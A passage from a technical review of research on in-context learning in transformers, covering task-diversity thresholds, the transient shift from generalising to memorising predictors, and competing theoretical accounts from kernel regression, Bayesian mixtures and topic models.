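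This change was gradual. Raventós and colleagues found the diversity threshold by giving the network more prompts for each task without adding tasks. Below the threshold, the extra data favoured memorising, and the network's predictions moved away from ridge regression. Above the threshold, which lay between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks, the extra data moved predictions closer to ridge regression on both training tasks and new tasks, even though more data about the same tasks would be expected to favour memorising. Doubling the number of training steps had the same effect as doubling the number of prompts per step, so the amount of data per task seems to be what matters. Because the results on either side of the threshold move further apart as data increase, Raventós and colleagues extrapolate from finite runs that the change would become abrupt with unlimited data.

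A small model with 4 layers had a lower threshold, near 2¹¹·⁵, or about 2,900 tasks. Training this model on eight times as much data as in the shortest runs did not move the threshold. Below the threshold, the model typically approached ridge regression early in training and then turned back towards dMMSE, a pattern known as transience. The time before it turned back grew roughly in proportion to M^0.47, where M is the number of tasks, so four times as many tasks almost doubled it. Above about 2¹⁰ tasks this relationship no longer held, and the model kept approaching ridge regression until training ended.

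The threshold also depended on the network and the problem:

| Change | Model | Effect on the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights | Base | Lower |
| More layers | Small | Higher |
| Wider internal vectors | Small | Higher |
| Wider internal vectors | Base | No clear change |
| Tasks with 8, 16 and 32 dimensions | Larger, 12 layers | About 2¹⁴, 2¹⁵ and 2¹⁶ |

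Memorising plausibly takes capacity, because the network has to store every task. If so, a larger network can memorise more tasks, and a penalty on its weights makes memorising harder. The small model had a low threshold but performed worse overall, so the low threshold was not a sign of a better method. Stronger weight decay also lowered the threshold but left the network's predictions further from ridge regression.

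The effect of dimension is harder to reconcile with retrieval. The threshold only doubled each time the dimension doubled, whereas retrieval would need exponentially more training tasks as dimensions are added. With 2²⁰ training tasks, the transformer stayed close to ridge regression as the dimension rose from 8 to 32, while dMMSE fell further behind.

### Why the result counts against pure retrieval

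For any finite M, the optimum of the training objective is dMMSE, the memorising predictor, so a network that answers like ridge regression solves unseen tasks by missing that optimum. On the retrieval view, more training on the same tasks should bring a network closer to dMMSE, but above the threshold it moved networks further away.

The training tasks were also too far from the new ones to substitute for them. By a rough calculation, the nearest of 2¹⁵ random vectors in 8 dimensions typically differs from a new vector by about a third of the new vector's length. Raventós and colleagues also tested vectors halfway between pairs of training vectors, scaled to a normal length. At these midpoints, the network did no better than dMMSE when trained on 2⁵ tasks, but matched ridge regression when trained on 2¹⁵.

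Raventós and colleagues also tested whether retrieval could explain the result if the network stored its training tasks imprecisely, with the imprecision happening to cover the gaps between them. They replaced each training vector in dMMSE with a small Gaussian cloud and chose the cloud width that worked best on new tasks. With 2¹³ or more training tasks, the transformer still did better than this blurred predictor. This simple kind of imprecise storage cannot explain the result, although a different form of compression might.

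Another reply is that the networks had not finished training. The small model's long runs make this less likely but don't rule it out, because they too were finite and their learning rate, the size of each weight update, shrank to zero by the end. Researchers still disagree about why networks miss the optimum, and *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* treats generalisation as a stage on the way to memorising. Later work also proposes other explanations for the threshold.

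Raventós and colleagues call the behaviour above the threshold "non-Bayesian", but only relative to a prior that contains just the training tasks. Ridge regression is the Bayesian answer when the prior is the whole Gaussian distribution. The experiment therefore refutes the claim that the network's prior contains only the tasks it trained on, but the network could still be described as doing Bayesian inference.

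### The test tasks came from the training distribution

The abstract of the 2023 paper says that transformers can solve "fundamentally new tasks". Maleki and colleagues similarly call success on task vectors absent from training "true" in-context learning, and count it as out-of-distribution generalisation. However, all the new vectors in the main experiments came from the same Gaussian distribution as the training vectors, so the tasks were unseen but still within the training range. The midpoints lay in the same region too.

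The objection matters because ridge regression uses a good deal of information about that distribution, namely that the rule is linear, that the noise has variance 0.25 and that the weights vary around zero with variance 1. A network can learn all of this from a large sample of training tasks. When Raventós and colleagues instead drew the tasks from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, the threshold again fell between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵. Above it, the networks approached the best predictor for the Laplace distribution, so they had apparently learned which tasks to expect as well as how to fit a line.

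Matching ridge regression on Gaussian tasks also doesn't show that a network would match it on other tasks. In the one-dimensional example, ridge regression still works for a slope of 3, estimating 2.4 after one example and 2.95 after 16. A network that had learned to approximate the formula only where training tasks are common might fail at that slope, and the experiments on unseen tasks would not have revealed the failure. Out-of-range tests can reveal it, and tests on new function families move further from the training tasks. Wang and colleagues found that transformers tested on new families behaved as if they were fitting a function from the training family to the examples, as a method limited to that family would.

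## The view that a memorising and a generalising mechanism compete

Some of the small networks that Raventós and colleagues trained came close to ridge regression and then moved back towards the memorising predictor. Neither of the previous views explains this well, because a network that can only retrieve known tasks should never approach ridge regression, and it is not obvious why a network would lose a general method once it had acquired one.

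A third view is that both solutions can form in one network. Task diversity and training time then determine which one controls the output. A generalising solution does not grow with the number of training tasks, so it can form early. A memorising solution takes longer to build when there are more tasks, but once formed, it predicts the training tasks better. With few tasks, the network memorises before it can generalise. With an intermediate number, it generalises first and memorises later, and with very many, it may never finish memorising.

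Some experiments support this view by finding or altering the mechanisms inside a network. Others show only that a mixture of the two ideal predictors matches the network's outputs, but a network with a single mechanism might produce the same outputs.

### Transience in image classification

Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained networks to label images of handwritten characters. Each prompt contained eight labelled images and a ninth without a label. Three of the eight showed the same character as the ninth, so the network could copy their label. Each character also kept the same label throughout training, so the network could store the labels in its weights and ignore the labelled images in the prompt. Storing labels in the weights is a more literal kind of memorising than in the coin example, where the memorising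 predictor still relies on the prompt.

The researchers tested for copying by randomly relabelling the characters 0 and 1 in each prompt, which made stored labels useless. A 12-layer network trained on 1,600 characters became good at this test, then gradually lost the ability while its training loss kept falling. Chan and colleagues had used the same settings in 2022 but stopped training after 500,000 steps, before accuracy peaked. Copying alone could solve every training prompt, so the training data did not require the change.

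Deeper networks lost the ability at a similar rate. Adding more characters slowed the loss more than adding more images of each character. With the total fixed at 256,000 images, a network trained on 12,800 characters reached a higher peak and declined more slowly than one trained on 1,600. A moderate penalty on large weights prevented the decline during the runs, but the decline reappeared under a stronger penalty.

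Singh and colleagues suspected that copying and stored labels compete for space in the residual stream. Copying lasted longer in networks with a wider stream. Extra width did not consistently help when the training data allowed only copying, but it did help when the data allowed only stored labels. Width therefore seems to have prolonged copying by reducing interference between the two mechanisms. This evidence is indirect because it rests on accuracy alone, and the researchers presented it as preliminary.

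### A race between two learning speeds

Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization*, argue that the diversity threshold in their network depends on the relative speeds at which it learns to memorise and to generalise. They reject, in this case, the explanation that a network has to generalise because it runs out of room to memorise.

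The experiment used K random vectors, each with a fixed label of +1 or −1. K is the task diversity, although the vectors are items to classify and not tasks in the usual sense. Each prompt listed 100 labelled vectors and then repeated one of them without its label. The model had one attention layer followed by a small feedforward network. With far fewer than 10,000 vectors, it memorised the labels and failed on new vectors. With far more, it copied labels from the prompt and failed when the prompt did not contain the vector it had to label. Near the threshold, runs from different random starts ended in one state or the other, and rarely in between.

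To explain this, Nguyen and Reddy built a simplified model in which the feedforward network stores labels, the attention head copies them, and the two add their scores:

score = z + w Σⱼ aⱼℓⱼ, where aⱼ is proportional to exp(β xⱼ·x_query)

The stored answer contributes z. Each label ℓⱼ in the prompt counts in proportion to the attention aⱼ on its vector. The number β sets how sharply attention focuses on the matching vector, and w sets how much the copied label counts. Both start near zero, and early in training they grow approximately as

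dw/dt = (c/N)(e^β − c₂w)

dβ/dt = (c/N) w e^β

Here N is the number of labelled vectors in the prompt, and c is the average probability that the feedforward network still gives to the wrong label. The factor c₂ lies between 0 and 1 and also depends on the feedforward network. Before any learning, c is one half, and it shrinks as the feedforward network memorises. Because c multiplies both equations, memorising slows the growth of copying, and if the network finishes memorising early, copying never forms. Copying contributes almost nothing at first, so it does not slow memorising. The two mechanisms share no parts in this model. They compete because both reduce the same training loss, so the error that one removes can no longer train the other.

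Copying therefore forms only if it takes less time to learn than memorising. In the simplified model, the time to learn copying is proportional to N, the length of the prompt. Nguyen and Reddy measured the time to memorise in separate feedforward networks and found that it grew as K^0.7. The two times are equal when K is proportional to N^(1/0.7), or about N^1.43, so doubling the prompt length should raise this threshold about 2.7 times. The exponent measured in the original transformer was 1.41.

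The same measurements count against the capacity explanation. If a network lacked the capacity to memorise the labels, some error would remain however long it trained. The feedforward networks eliminated their error fast enough to give a finite memorising time for every K from 500 to 50,000, which extends well above the threshold. So the full network could apparently have memorised 20,000 labels, but it learned to copy first. Nguyen and Reddy accept that capacity may set the threshold in other networks.

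Their model also predicted that fewer runs would learn to copy when every prompt has exactly 50 labels of each kind, and far fewer did. When the labels are random instead, the correct answer is slightly more likely to be the majority label, because the matching vector's label is part of the count. Learning this weak correlation pushes w in the right direction, and balancing the labels removes the correlation.

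Transience follows if training penalises w. Once copying has formed, memorising continues very slowly, because little error remains to drive it. With a penalty of strength λ, w settles where

w e^w = c₃/λ

and c₃ measures the error that the stored labels would leave on their own. If λ is 0.001, then w is about 5.2 when c₃ is 1, but only 0.57 when c₃ has fallen to 0.001. Copying fades because it no longer reduces the loss enough to justify its penalty. Without a penalty on w, the model predicts that copying will last. This fits the 2023 image experiments, in which a penalty on only the feedforward layers or only the image encoder helped to preserve copying, while a penalty on only the attention layers did not.

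Nguyen and Reddy assumed that the two mechanisms were separate rather than deriving this from the transformer. They tested six predictions of this assumption on the original network. One prediction was an approximate relation between the network's losses on copying and on recall, and the measurements matched it closely from the time copying formed until it faded. A wrong assumption would be unlikely to pass all six tests. However, the tests used only losses, accuracies and learning times, so they support the separation without showing where in the network each mechanism is.

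### Markov chains and four ways to predict them

Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, found a similar pattern in tasks closer to language. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences from Markov chains, processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. Each chain had ten states and its own table of transition probabilities, and training used between 4 and 2,048 chains. Four algorithms accounted for the networks' predictions:

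| What the algorithm counts in the prompt | Weighs up the training chains | Uses the prompt alone |
|---|---|---|
| Single states | Unigram retrieval | Unigram inference |
| Transitions between states | Bigram retrieval | Bigram inference |

Bigram retrieval corresponds to the memorising predictor, and bigram inference corresponds to the generalising one. The unigram versions are cruder because they ignore the order of the states.

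The researchers used two tests to distinguish the algorithms. In the first, they shuffled the prompt, which destroys information about transitions and so changes the predictions only if the network uses that information. In the second, which detects retrieval, they gave the network a sequence from a new chain and checked whether its predictions were closer to the training tables than to a new set of random tables. At intermediate diversity, networks began with retrieval, switched to bigram inference and slowly returned to retrieval. With 128 training chains, the error on unseen chains dropped sharply after about 600 steps and later rose, while the error on training chains did not rise.

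Park and colleagues then modelled each network's output as a weighted average of the four algorithms. They chose the weights using only sequences from training chains, and the same weights predicted how the error on unseen chains rose and fell during training. This is a harder test than closely fitting the sequences used to choose the weights.

Making the residual stream four times as wide raised the number of chains needed for bigram inference 16-fold, to 1,024. Park and colleagues infer that a wider network memorises faster, since it can still run bigram inference. They also point out that it has more weights in which to store the tables. Either speed or capacity could therefore explain the result, as well as Raventós and colleagues' finding that larger versions of their small model had higher thresholds.

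### A formula for the balance between the predictors

Park and colleagues had to fit new weights for every network and every stage of training. Wurgaft and colleagues replaced the fitted weights with a formula that also suggests why the balance changes.

They began with three kinds of task: urns containing several types of ball, linear regression, and a noisy version of Nguyen and Reddy's classification task. For each, they calculated the memorising and generalising predictors and measured which one a network's outputs resembled more. In classification, the memorising predictor recalls the label of the nearest training items and ignores the examples in the prompt.

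They then treated training as if a Bayesian learner were choosing between the two predictors. The learner assigns a probability p to the memorising predictor and averages the forecasts:

forecast = p × memorising forecast + (1 − p) × generalising forecast

The probability depends on how well each predictor explains the training data and on how complex it is:

log(p/(1 − p)) = γ N^(1−α) ΔL − ΔK

In this formula, N is the number of training steps. ΔL is the difference between the two predictors' average losses on the training tasks, positive when the memorising predictor does better. ΔK is the extra complexity of the memorising predictor. To estimate complexity, the researchers compressed each predictor's code together with any data it needs, such as a table of all the training urns, and took the smallest file that four compression programs produced. They raised each file size to the power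 β before subtracting, so β sets how strongly complexity counts. The exponent α accounts for networks gaining less from each step as training goes on, and γ sets the scale of the evidence.

Suppose ΔK is 20, γΔL is 0.1 and α is 0.5. After 10,000 steps, the evidence for the memorising predictor is 0.1 × √10,000 = 10, which is below 20, so the forecast comes almost entirely from the generalising predictor. After 40,000 steps, the evidence reaches 20 and the two predictors have equal weight. After 90,000 steps, the evidence is 30 and the forecast comes almost entirely from the memorising predictor. The generalising predictor therefore dominates early in training because it is simpler, and the memorising predictor takes over later because it is more accurate.

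Solving for the step at which the weights are equal gives

N* = (ΔK/(γΔL))^(1/(1−α))

More tasks make the memorising predictor more complex, because it has more to store. They also reduce its advantage in accuracy, because the training tasks lie closer together. If extra tasks double ΔK and halve ΔL in the example, N* rises from 40,000 steps to 640,000. The formula therefore predicts that the time to transience grows faster than linearly with the number of tasks. If the two predictors became almost equally accurate, this time could become so long that the network would in practice always generalise. The diversity threshold would then be the number of tasks beyond which training runs are too short to reach the switch to memorising.

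The formula fits the networks' behaviour closely. Each set of conditions covered 11 levels of task diversity throughout training, and the researchers fitted three parameters, α, β and γ, to 80% of the combinations of diversity and training time. Across 72 such sets, the formula explained an average of 97% of the variance in the regression networks' predictions. Agreement averaged 0.92 in classification, and the rank correlation was 0.97 for the urns. The estimated p also correlated at 0.98 or higher with the networks' measured position between the two predictors, although the researchers had not fitted the formula to that position. The best value of β was smaller in networks with wider feedforward layers, as if they had a weaker penalty on complexity.

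To measure the time to transience at high diversity, Wurgaft and colleagues trained networks on 256 urns for 2 million steps and on 512 urns for 10 million. The time did grow faster than the number of urns, but the last two points departed from the formula's prediction. Raventós and colleagues had found much slower growth in regression, roughly M^0.47 for M tasks. The two studies used different tasks and timed different moments, since Raventós and colleagues timed when a network turned back and Wurgaft and colleagues when it was halfway to memorising. Neither result settles how the time grows in general.

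The two groups also disagree about what happens above the threshold. Raventós and colleagues reported that more training brings these networks closer to ridge regression. Wurgaft and colleagues confirmed this in regression with 256 and 512 tasks, but found that the networks approached the memorising predictor even faster. They think this refutes the claim that such networks only become more general with training. The finding undermines the extrapolation to unlimited training but not the original measurements, and none of these networks had switched to memorising.

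In three classification conditions, the formula's success depended on an adjustment. The compressed files did not reflect how easily a transformer memorises a few items, so the researchers multiplied the size of the generalising predictor's code by five. Networks trained with a constant learning rate also often did not memorise fully, which the formula does not predict. Gradually lowering the rate sometimes corrected this, but small changes to the schedule could bring the problem back.

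### What a good mixture can and cannot show

The coin example shows why a well-fitting mixture does not prove that a network contains two mechanisms. After 60 heads in 100 flips of the new coin, the memorising predictor forecasts 0.80 and the generalising one 0.60. A network that forecasts 0.70 may be averaging two internal answers, or it may have one mechanism that stores each training coin imprecisely, as a range of nearby biases. When the ranges are wide, this single mechanism forecasts about 0.60, and as they narrow with training, its forecast moves to 0.80. The change would look like a memorising predictor replacing a generalising one, although the network had only come to store the training coins more precisely.

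This alternative has difficulty explaining the regression results, where Raventós and colleagues found that networks trained on 2¹³ or more tasks did better than a blurred memorising predictor. A close fit over many prompts also rules out single mechanisms that would produce a different pattern of errors. However, Wurgaft and colleagues fitted their formula to prompts from training tasks, on which the two predictors differ least. They describe their account as top-down and say it does not explain how a transformer weighs the two solutions. Because the account is not tied to one circuit, it has the advantage of covering transience in one-layer networks that never form induction heads, but it also explains little about what any circuit does.

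### Transience and the shape of the loss landscape

Fitting a mixture also requires the researcher to choose the predictors beforehand. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, avoided this by using principal component analysis to find the directions in which networks' predictions varied most. They trained two-layer transformers on 8-dimensional regression with between 1 and 2¹⁵ tasks, and recorded each network's predictions on the same 512 sequences throughout training. The second principal component corresponded to the difference between ridge regression and the memorising predictor, although neither had been used in the analysis.

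Networks trained on few tasks moved straight to the memorising predictor. Those with 16 to 128 tasks curved towards ridge regression on the way there, and those with 362 or more went to ridge regression and stayed. The axis between memorising and generalising is therefore a real feature of how these networks develop. But the two leading directions captured only 27.5% of the variation and, like the mixtures, they describe the networks' outputs rather than their internal mechanisms.

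To explain the curved paths, Carroll and colleagues turned to a theory of Bayesian learning in which each solution is a region in the space of possible weights. With n training samples, the theory favours the region with the lowest value of

n × loss + λ × log n

The number λ is the local learning coefficient, their measure of complexity. It acts as a count of the weights that a solution really ties down. If many small changes to the weights leave the loss almost the same, λ is low. The researchers estimated it by sampling weights near those of a trained network and measuring how much higher the loss was on average:

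λ ≈ b × n × (average loss nearby − loss of the trained network)

where b is a fixed scaling factor. Unlike the size of a compressed program, this measure depends on the network that implements the solution.

The loss term grows faster than the complexity term as the number of samples increases, so the favoured region can change. If memorising lowers the loss by 0.01 but raises λ by 10, the theory favours generalising up to about 9,100 samples and memorising beyond that. If memorising lowers the loss by only 0.005, the change happens at about 20,000 samples.

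The measurements partly agreed with this account. Among networks that ended up memorising, λ rose with the number of tasks and overtook the value for ridge regression at about the task diversity where transience began. Carroll and colleagues had not expected λ to stop rising above 32 tasks, as it did, and this may mean that the networks memorised incompletely. The theory also implies that memorisation should always replace ridge regression eventually, but above the threshold it never did. They considered limited capacity and insufficient training as explanations but reached no firm conclusion. The theory is only an analogy, because networks learn by gradient descent and not by Bayesian inference.

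Their account differs from Nguyen and Reddy's on a point that matters for the whole view that the two mechanisms compete. It describes two regions of weight space that a network can occupy at different times, so it does not require a memorising circuit to grow inside a network while a generalising one is still at work.

### Interventions inside the network

The weights and neurons can show whether the two solutions coexist. Park and colleagues report preliminary evidence from their Markov-chain networks. When a network's outputs matched retrieval, they could reconstruct the training chains' transition tables from its feedforward neurons, including after it had returned to retrieval late in training. They could not do so while the network was using bigram inference. A mixture of curves could not have shown this link between neurons and behaviour, but the result gives no sign that a network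 keeps complete tables stored while it generalises.

The strongest causal evidence comes from *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025). The paper again used the handwritten characters, but with a network small enough to analyse in detail, which had two attention layers and no feedforward layers. Each prompt contained two labelled images, one of which showed the same character as the image to be labelled.

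By the end of training, the network had memorised which label belongs to which character, but it could use this only to choose between the labels in the prompt. When the correct label was missing from the prompt, accuracy barely rose above chance. When the correct label was present, the network chose it even if it was beside the wrong image. When the prompt swapped the two labels, the network gave the swapped label early in training, as copying would, and the original label later.

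At the copying stage, the network used induction heads, and its first-layer heads attended to the preceding position. Later, the first-layer heads attended to the current position instead, and the second-layer heads attended to whichever label had been paired with the character in training. Forcing a second-layer head to attend to one label or the other changed the output accordingly, so these heads copy the label they attend to.

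Singh and colleagues then swapped layers between different stages of training. Replacing the second layer with its final version barely changed the network's behaviour at any stage after the initial learning, even the stage at which it copied from the prompt. When they combined the first layer from one stage with second layers from later stages, the network behaved as it had at the stage the first layer came from. The change of strategy therefore happened almost entirely in the first layer, and both strategies used nearly the same second layer.

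The two strategies share a layer, so one can help the other to form. A network trained on prompts with randomly reassigned labels, which only copying can solve, learned very slowly. It learned to copy quickly when the researchers gave it the second layer of a network that had finished the usual training. That layer might have kept traces of an earlier copying stage, so they repeated the test with second layers from a network whose training data had never allowed copying. Layers taken after between about 10 million and 32 million training sequences still helped, but earlier and later ones did not. Once the memorising strategy had fully formed, switching to data that allowed both strategies no longer produced any copying.

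The paper calls this combination of cooperation and competition "coopetition", and represents it in a small mathematical model. Copying and memorising both require parts b and c, but copying also requires a, and memorising also requires d. A penalty discourages keeping both a and d. Part d is larger than a and slower to learn, but gives a lower final loss. In simulations, a grows first, along with b and c, then shrinks to zero as d replaces it.

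This disagrees with Nguyen and Reddy's assumption that the mechanisms are independent, but a difference between the networks may explain the disagreement. Nguyen and Reddy's transformer had a feedforward network that could store labels while the attention head copied them. Singh and colleagues' network had only attention heads, which had to do both jobs. How much the mechanisms share may therefore depend on the architecture, which Gibson and colleagues later investigated by tracing circuits.

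The small model also implies that copying should last if it is faster to learn and equally accurate in the end. Singh and colleagues reasoned that copying was at a disadvantage because the matching image in the prompt was a different drawing of the same character. When they used the identical drawing instead, the two-layer network kept copying until the end of training. Copying also showed no sign of decline in a 12-layer network with feedforward layers, trained on longer prompts.

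## The view that generalisation is unfinished memorisation

A fourth view explains transience with a single mechanism, rather than with one mechanism replacing another. In *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, Turnbull and Simon (2026) argue that a network moves towards the memorising predictor throughout training, and that the generalising predictor is roughly what it has learned partway there. On this view, success on unseen tasks is a form of underfitting, and it fades as training continues.

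### A curve and its straight-line approximation

The earlier example with two training slopes, +1 and −1, shows how this can happen. Every input had size 1 and the noise had variance 0.25. With only these two slopes, the formula for the memorising predictor simplifies to

ŵ = tanh(4s), where s = Σxⱼyⱼ

The function tanh is nearly straight around zero and flattens out at −1 and +1. A learner that can so far represent only straight lines cannot reproduce this curve, so it settles on the line that fits best. For training prompts with n examples, the line with the lowest average squared error is

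ŵ = s/(n + 0.25)

This is exactly ridge regression. If the true slope is 0.5, the line estimates it as 0.49 after 16 examples, while the full curve estimates it as 1.00. The learner handles the unseen slope well because it has not yet learned the bend in the curve.

The line matches ridge regression because it depends only on the mean and variance of the training slopes. The slopes +1 and −1 have mean 0 and variance 1, as does the Gaussian distribution that ridge regression assumes. The bend depends on finer statistics of the training slopes, which reflect the fact that no other slopes occur in training.

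### What kernel regression learns first

Turnbull and Simon developed this idea for kernel regression, a classical method whose behaviour is much easier to calculate than a transformer's. Kernel regression uses a fixed function, called the kernel, to measure how similar a new input is to each training input, and predicts the output from those similarities. Equivalently, it describes every input by a fixed set of features, and training adjusts only their weights. A transformer also changes its features during training, which researchers call feature learning. Kernel regression cannot do this, so it cannot form circuits.

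In this case the input is a whole prompt, written out as one long list of numbers. A prompt with 16 examples in 8 dimensions contains 16 × 9 + 8 = 152 of them. The theory splits any function of the prompt into components, each with an eigenvalue λ that measures how readily the kernel learns it. After n training prompts, kernel regression has learned a fraction

λ/(λ + ζ)

of a component, where ζ shrinks as n grows. When ζ is 0.01, for example, it has learned 99% of a component with λ = 1, but only 1% of a component with λ = 0.0001.

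The kernels that Turnbull and Simon studied treat all directions alike, and for these kernels simpler polynomials have larger eigenvalues. The degree of a polynomial is the largest number of prompt entries that it multiplies together, so kernel regression learns low-degree components first. The memorising predictor has components of every odd degree, and each higher degree brings in a finer statistic of the training tasks:

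| Degree | Typical term | New statistic of the training tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x_new | Mean |
| 3 | Σyᵢ(xᵢ·x_new) | Covariance, the spread in each direction |
| 5 | Two factors of Σyᵢxᵢ, times x_new | Skewness, a third-order measure of asymmetry |
| 7 | Three factors of Σyᵢxᵢ, times x_new | Kurtosis, a fourth-order measure of how heavy the tails are |

A Gaussian distribution has a mean and a covariance, but its skewness, excess kurtosis and all corresponding higher-order statistics are zero. Ridge regression is the best predictor for Gaussian tasks, so it lacks the components that depend on those statistics and consists mainly of the degree-3 term, which is the sum that one step of gradient descent produces. The memorising predictor also contains this term, but it has higher-degree terms too, because a finite set of tasks is never exactly Gaussian.

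Ridge regression matches the degree-3 part only approximately. However, replacing the training tasks in the memorising predictor with a Gaussian distribution of the same mean and covariance gives exactly ridge regression with that mean and covariance.

### Three phases of learning

As the number of training prompts grows, kernel regression goes through three phases. At first it predicts from the mean of the training tasks, whatever the examples in the prompt show. After roughly L²d²/2 prompts, where L is the number of examples and d the number of dimensions, it has learned the degree-3 part. On average, its estimate of a new task w is then

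m + L/(L + d + 1) × (w − m)

where m is the mean training task. In this phase it generalises. With far more prompts, it learns the higher-degree terms, which pull its estimate towards the nearest training task. The error on training tasks falls throughout, while the error on new tasks falls and then rises.

Exact kernel regression requires too much computation long before the memorising phase, so Turnbull and Simon also trained a two-layer network with a frozen first layer, which kept its features fixed. With 8 training tasks in 4 dimensions, its error on new tasks was lowest once it had learned the degree-3 term. The error began to rise after about 10 million prompts, as the network learned the degree-5 term. Transience can therefore occur in a network that cannot form circuits.

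### How much the degree-3 part recovers

With 16 examples in 8 dimensions, the fraction L/(L + d + 1) is 16/25, so if the mean training task is zero, the degree-3 part recovers 64% of the true task on average. It misses the rest because 16 random inputs do not cover the 8 dimensions evenly, and the degree-3 term cannot correct for this. Ridge regression does correct for it, and recovers more than 96% at the noise level that Raventós and colleagues used. One useful degree-5 term depends only on the mean and covariance, and would add (16 × 9)/(25 × 27), or 21%. Turnbull and Simon conjecture that transformers often learn this term earlier than a kernel would.

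Transformers must learn much more than the degree-3 part. Without noise, that part leaves an error of (d + 1)/(L + d + 1) after L examples in d dimensions, on a scale where always answering zero gives an error of 1. For 40 examples in 20 dimensions, this is 21/61, or 0.34, whereas the transformer in the first regression experiments reached 0.0006. The polynomial degree therefore describes how a kernel generalises, but not how a transformer does. The relation between the statistics may still carry over, in which case a transformer generalises while it relies on the mean and covariance of the training tasks, and starts to memorise when it picks up their finer statistics.

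### Generalising from four tasks

The theory implies that a few well-chosen tasks can be enough. Turnbull and Simon tested this with four tasks in three dimensions, which they adjusted to have a mean of zero and the same variance in every direction, so that the tasks formed the corners of a regular tetrahedron. With 96 examples per prompt, the degree-3 part should recover 96/100 of a new task.

The network with fixed features began to learn this part after about a million prompts and then generalised almost perfectly. It showed no sign of memorising by the end of training, after more than 800 million prompts. This was a single run, and according to the theory the network would eventually memorise. The result also depends heavily on how slowly fixed features learn high-degree terms. In Raventós and colleagues' experiments, transformers trained on up to about 64 random tasks behaved like the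 memorising predictor.

A similar difference appears when the number of random tasks varies. On regression in 8 dimensions, the network with fixed features came closer to ridge regression as the number of tasks rose to about 64, whereas the transformers had a diversity threshold above 16,000. Turnbull and Simon also stopped each run once its error came close to the predicted degree-3 error, before memorisation could start. Their theory explains why more tasks help, but it does not predict the transformers' threshold.

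### Removing the fourth-order statistics

In the most direct test of the theory on transformers, Turnbull and Simon kept the number of tasks fixed and changed only their arrangement. They trained 12-layer transformers on sets of 256 tasks in 8 dimensions, with 16 examples per prompt. Every set had a mean of zero and equal variance in every direction. One type of set was otherwise random. The other two were symmetric, with 128 vectors and their negatives, which removes skewness and every other odd-order statistic. They reduced the kurtosis to 30% of its starting value in one symmetric type and almost to zero in the other.

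All the transformers first approached ridge regression. Those trained on random sets started memorising first, and those trained on sets with reduced kurtosis started later. The transformers trained on sets with almost no kurtosis kept generalising until training ended, after about 19 million prompts.

The random sets differ from the symmetric ones in several ways, including their skewness. The procedure that adjusted the symmetric sets also lowered their sixth-order statistics. The comparison between the two symmetric sets is therefore cleaner evidence that kurtosis matters.

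The transformers memorised symmetric sets later than random ones, or not at all, and a shortage of storage does not explain this. A network can store a symmetric set as 128 vectors and a rule for reversing them, so these sets should be easier to memorise than random ones. The memorising predictor's error on new tasks also differed only slightly between the sets, so the onset of memorising does not simply reflect a change in the target.

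### The shape of the task set

These results suggest another reason task diversity helps. In a random sample of T tasks, each higher-order statistic typically deviates from its Gaussian value by an amount proportional to 1/√T. A larger set is therefore usually closer to Gaussian, but a carefully arranged set can be just as close with fewer tasks. Turnbull and Simon conclude that what matters is "how Gaussian the training tasks are, not how many there are".

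That conclusion goes too far, because the number of tasks still sets limits. Fewer than d + 1 tasks cannot vary around their mean in all d dimensions, and the degree-3 part recovers nothing in the directions they miss. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2025) presents a theory of linear attention in which the change from memorising to generalising likewise comes when the number of tasks equals the number of dimensions.

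The ideal shape also need not be Gaussian. Raventós and colleagues trained transformers on many tasks drawn from a Laplace distribution, which has high kurtosis. These transformers learned something beyond the mean and covariance, and generalised better as a result. A more general version of the claim would be that a network generalises as long as the statistics it has learned match those of the distribution the tasks came from. Turnbull and Simon tested only Gaussian tasks, for which the two versions agree.

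*How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (Azizian and Hasan, 2025) also finds that the shape of the distribution matters. It derives a trade-off for heavy-tailed distributions, in which extreme tasks are relatively common. Heavy tails make a model better at selecting the right task when the test distribution shifts, but harm generalisation, especially when data are scarce.

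### A topic model with two data scales

Two other models from late 2026 also describe how in-context learning arises as training proceeds or data accumulate. Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, analysed documents whose words come from one of D topics. Each topic is a list of probabilities for K possible words, and the order of the words carries no information. This is the same problem as the urns of Wurgaft and colleagues. The generalising predictor extends the coin formula to K outcomes and forecasts each word with probability

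(count of the word + 1)/(words so far + K)

Apart from a scaling factor, this forecast is a linear function of the counts. A learner that has to find such a function from data must estimate about K² numbers, however many topics there are. The memorising predictor needs the probabilities of all the topics, which are about D × K numbers. Cagnetta and Christensen showed that the loss of an ideal learner exceeds that of the memorising predictor by about

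DK/(2 × number of training words)

With 512 topics and 32 possible words, DK is 16,384, so the excess is about 0.5 after 16,384 training words and 0.05 after ten times as many. The formula is accurate only for large amounts of data. Doubling the number of topics doubles the data needed to memorise but doesn't change the data needed to generalise. With enough topics, the model therefore generalises before it memorises, and keeps generalising for longer.

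One-layer transformers followed both scales. When the researchers plotted the loss on training topics against the number of training words divided by DK, the curves for different numbers of topics and words overlapped. The error on new topics rose at the predicted point. The researchers did not fit any parameter of the theory to these results. Cagnetta and Christensen conclude that transience is inevitable as the data grow, unless something limits the network's size or training.

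Their theory agrees with Turnbull and Simon's that generalisation comes first because it is simpler. But it treats the generalising and memorising predictors as separate solutions with separate data requirements, whereas Turnbull and Simon treat the generalising predictor as an incomplete version of the memorising one. The topics are also random, so the theory relates memorisation to the number of topics and doesn't test the effect of the topic set's shape.

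One result in the topic model is some evidence against the idea that transformers memorise by learning successively finer statistics. Classical methods that reconstruct the topics from low-order statistics need an amount of data that grows with D², while the transformers needed an amount that grew only with D. The comparison is rough, because data is counted differently in the two calculations. But it suggests that transformers learn the topics in a more efficient way, and that the order of learning seen in regression may not hold for every task.

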